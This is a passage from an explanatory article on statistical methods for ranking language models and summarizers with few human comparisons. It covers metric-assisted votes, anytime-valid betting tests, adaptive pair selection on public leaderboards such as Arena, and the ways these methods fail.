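But with only 40 human comparisons among 16 systems, the ranking depended mostly on the metric's judgments, and Mohankumar and Khapra had trained that metric on 11,000 human-labelled examples from five other systems in the same E2E challenge. An organisation evaluating summaries for the first time would have no such labels. On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, every metric they tried agreed with people on less than half of the comparisons, so they left it out of these tests. Newer model judges may do better, but the evaluator should still check them on a few human labels first, as Mohankumar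 and Khapra advise.

Randomly mixing human and metric votes can lead to choosing the wrong system, however many votes people cast. Suppose people prefer system A to system B 55% of the time, but the metric scores A higher only 40% of the time. If the metric supplies 80% of the votes, A's expected win rate is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 40% = 43%, so B is chosen. Unlike prediction-powered inference, random mixing doesn't use the human votes to correct the metric's bias.

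Eliminating systems by a metric's predictions can drop the true winner before anyone has judged it. The usual setting removed any system with a predicted Copeland score (the share of rivals it beats) below 0.8. Among ten summarizers, a system ranked third by the metric is predicted to beat seven of its nine rivals, so it scores 0.78 and is removed. To reduce this risk, Mohankumar and Khapra add a margin for the metric's uncertainty to each predicted win rate before calculating the score.

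The margin shrinks as the number of articles grows, so it can be very small. If the metric's prediction for a single article has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average over 300 articles is about 0.006. The usual setting adds half of that, so a predicted win rate of 49% rises only to 49.3%. The margin covers random error in the predictions but not a consistent bias against one system. A safer rule would drop only systems that finish far behind on the metric and also lose a small number of human comparisons.

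### Knowing when to stop

Stopping early requires a test that allows for repeated checks. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times as scores came in. Methods designed for a single check at the 5% level produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30–51% of runs.

*Anytime-valid* tests keep the error rate at 5% even if the evaluator checks after every vote. Many work like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit and bets on system A in every comparison. Their wealth is multiplied by 1.2 when A wins and by 0.8 when A loses. If A is no better than B, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The evaluator can declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches 20. A second gambler bets on B in the same way.

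If people prefer A 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.02 per comparison, so the wealth takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach 20. If the true win rate is 55%, these bets are too large and the wealth tends to shrink slightly. Practical methods therefore adjust the size of the bet. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use earlier votes to set it, while Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of several gamblers who bet different amounts.

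Testing many pairs requires a higher threshold. Khosravi and Huo's own method doesn't handle pairwise votes, but *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SERPANT, which does. It chooses pairs as in a tournament and can stop early, and an extension finds the best few systems instead of only the best one. SERPANT applies the Bonferroni correction to all possible claims that one system beats another. Ten systems allow 90 such claims, so the wealth has to reach 90/0.05 = 1,800. With the bets above, a pair with a true win rate of 60% takes about 370 comparisons to reach that threshold.

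### From the best system to a full ranking

An algorithm that looks for the best system soon stops comparing the others, so it leaves their order uncertain. In the four-system example, C might well be worse than D. This uncertainty matters if researchers want to publish a ranking, but not if the organisation only wants to choose a summarizer.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank all the systems with a sorting algorithm. The algorithm picks two systems, annotators compare them until the betting test determines a winner, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next pair. For example, merge sort needs results for at most 25 of the 45 possible pairs of ten systems.

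On human votes for 46 chatbots, the method used about 10% of the available judgments. Its ranking agreed with people's preferences 61.0% of the time, averaged over pairs, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley-Terry ranking based on all the votes and 50% for a random order. The method used 22% of the judgments on a second set of human votes and 7%, the lowest share, on a dataset of simulated human preferences.

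Part of the saving in judgments comes from allowing a higher error rate when two systems are nearly tied and a result would take many judgments. This hardly affects average agreement, but it makes the order of neighbouring systems less trustworthy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also had a language model choose informative prompts, but this saved less. Choosing prompts this way needed fewer judgments than random selection in only 57–59% of trials.

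If several facets matter, there may be no single best system. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, instead look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of systems that no other system beats on every facet. Their algorithm stops gathering votes on a system once it is clear whether that system is on the frontier. They tested it on three datasets of public votes, using types of task such as coding and mathematics in place of facets. A version that kept sampling every system needed 4 to 17 times as many comparisons.

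Every method found the correct frontier in every run, so the stopping rule may be stricter than necessary. The frontier can also leave too many models to choose between. It contained three of 35 models in one dataset but five of eight in another.

### How public leaderboards choose pairs

Public leaderboards have to rank many models while new ones keep arriving. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

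chance of choosing a pair ∝ σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and σ measures how much those votes vary. If two pairs have equally variable votes, the rule is about 30 times as likely to choose one with 10 votes as one with 100. The rule is meant to estimate every win rate, so unlike a dueling bandit, it also collects votes on pairs of weak models.

In a simulation, random selection needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the models' Bradley-Terry scores. Each score combines votes from many pairs, so the choice of pairs matters less.

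The site, now called Arena, has a simpler policy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, but new and leading models are selected more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The site favors new and leading models partly for statistical efficiency and partly because, as it explained when it was called LMArena, visitors want to use the best and newest models.

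*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside ordinary apps. A new model first plays placement matches, which work like a binary search. It is compared with the model in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. With 49 models, this takes about six steps. The leaderboard then mostly compares models with similar ratings, and favors those that have had few comparisons. An unlucky early result can put a new model in the wrong half, so its first rating is provisional.

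*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena for selecting proprietary models for comparison more often than open ones. It estimated that 83 open-weight models together received only 29.7% of the data, as quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them.

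More votes make a model's score more precise but shouldn't raise it, as long as the leaderboard corrects for some pairs being compared more often than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that without a correction, frequently chosen pairs have more influence, and the choice of pairs can change the ranking even with unlimited votes.

In the earlier example, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first if all pairs get equal numbers of votes, but it ranks A first if A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C, even though the preferences are the same.

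The usual correction divides each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, and Arena's policy includes reweighting of this kind. An evaluator who chooses pairs adaptively should therefore record the probability of each choice. The correction can't help with pairs the evaluator never shows, and it makes scores noisier when a few votes from rarely chosen pairs carry large weights.

### When adaptive choice can fail

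RMED and several other efficient algorithms assume that there is a Condorcet winner, a system that beats every other. All 13 of Mohankumar and Khapra's datasets had one, as did the four Chatbot Arena tasks that Gharat and colleagues examined. If the best systems form a cycle instead, the four-system procedure would eventually rule out all of them. Some algorithms avoid this assumption by looking for the system with the highest Copeland score, but they need more comparisons. On the TL;DR data, the most efficient of these needed 1,354 comparisons, not many more than RMED's 1,162, but on the E2E data the most efficient needed 15,065, four times as many as RMED.

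Choosing pairs adaptively also helps little when no system clearly leads. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), adaptive choice did no better than uniform sampling on one set of Arena votes. After 300 rounds, neither method was much better than chance at predicting which model people would prefer for a given type of prompt.

In principle, these algorithms need each answer before they choose the next pair, which is hard to arrange when many annotators work at once. But late answers seem to do little harm. On one translation dataset, RMED needed 864 comparisons with no delay, and when Mohankumar and Khapra delayed the feedback by different amounts, that number varied with a standard deviation of only 64. An evaluator can therefore send out comparisons in batches.

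A changing pool of annotators is more dangerous, because the algorithms assume that preferences stay the same throughout the study. In the earlier case, 70% of editors prefer summarizer A to B but only 40% of ordinary readers do. If editors make the first 100 comparisons, the range for A over B will be about 51–89%, so B will drop out before any reader judges it. With an even split, the readers' votes would still count. *Am-ELO* also attributes unstable leaderboard rankings partly to differences in annotators' abilities.

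The evaluator can prevent this by giving every round the same mix of annotators, in the same proportions as the people who will use the summaries. Betting tests also assume independent votes, so spreading the work over many people still helps. As a final check, the organisation could hold back 200 of its 3,000 comparisons to test the winner against systems that dropped out early, using annotators who took no part in earlier rounds.
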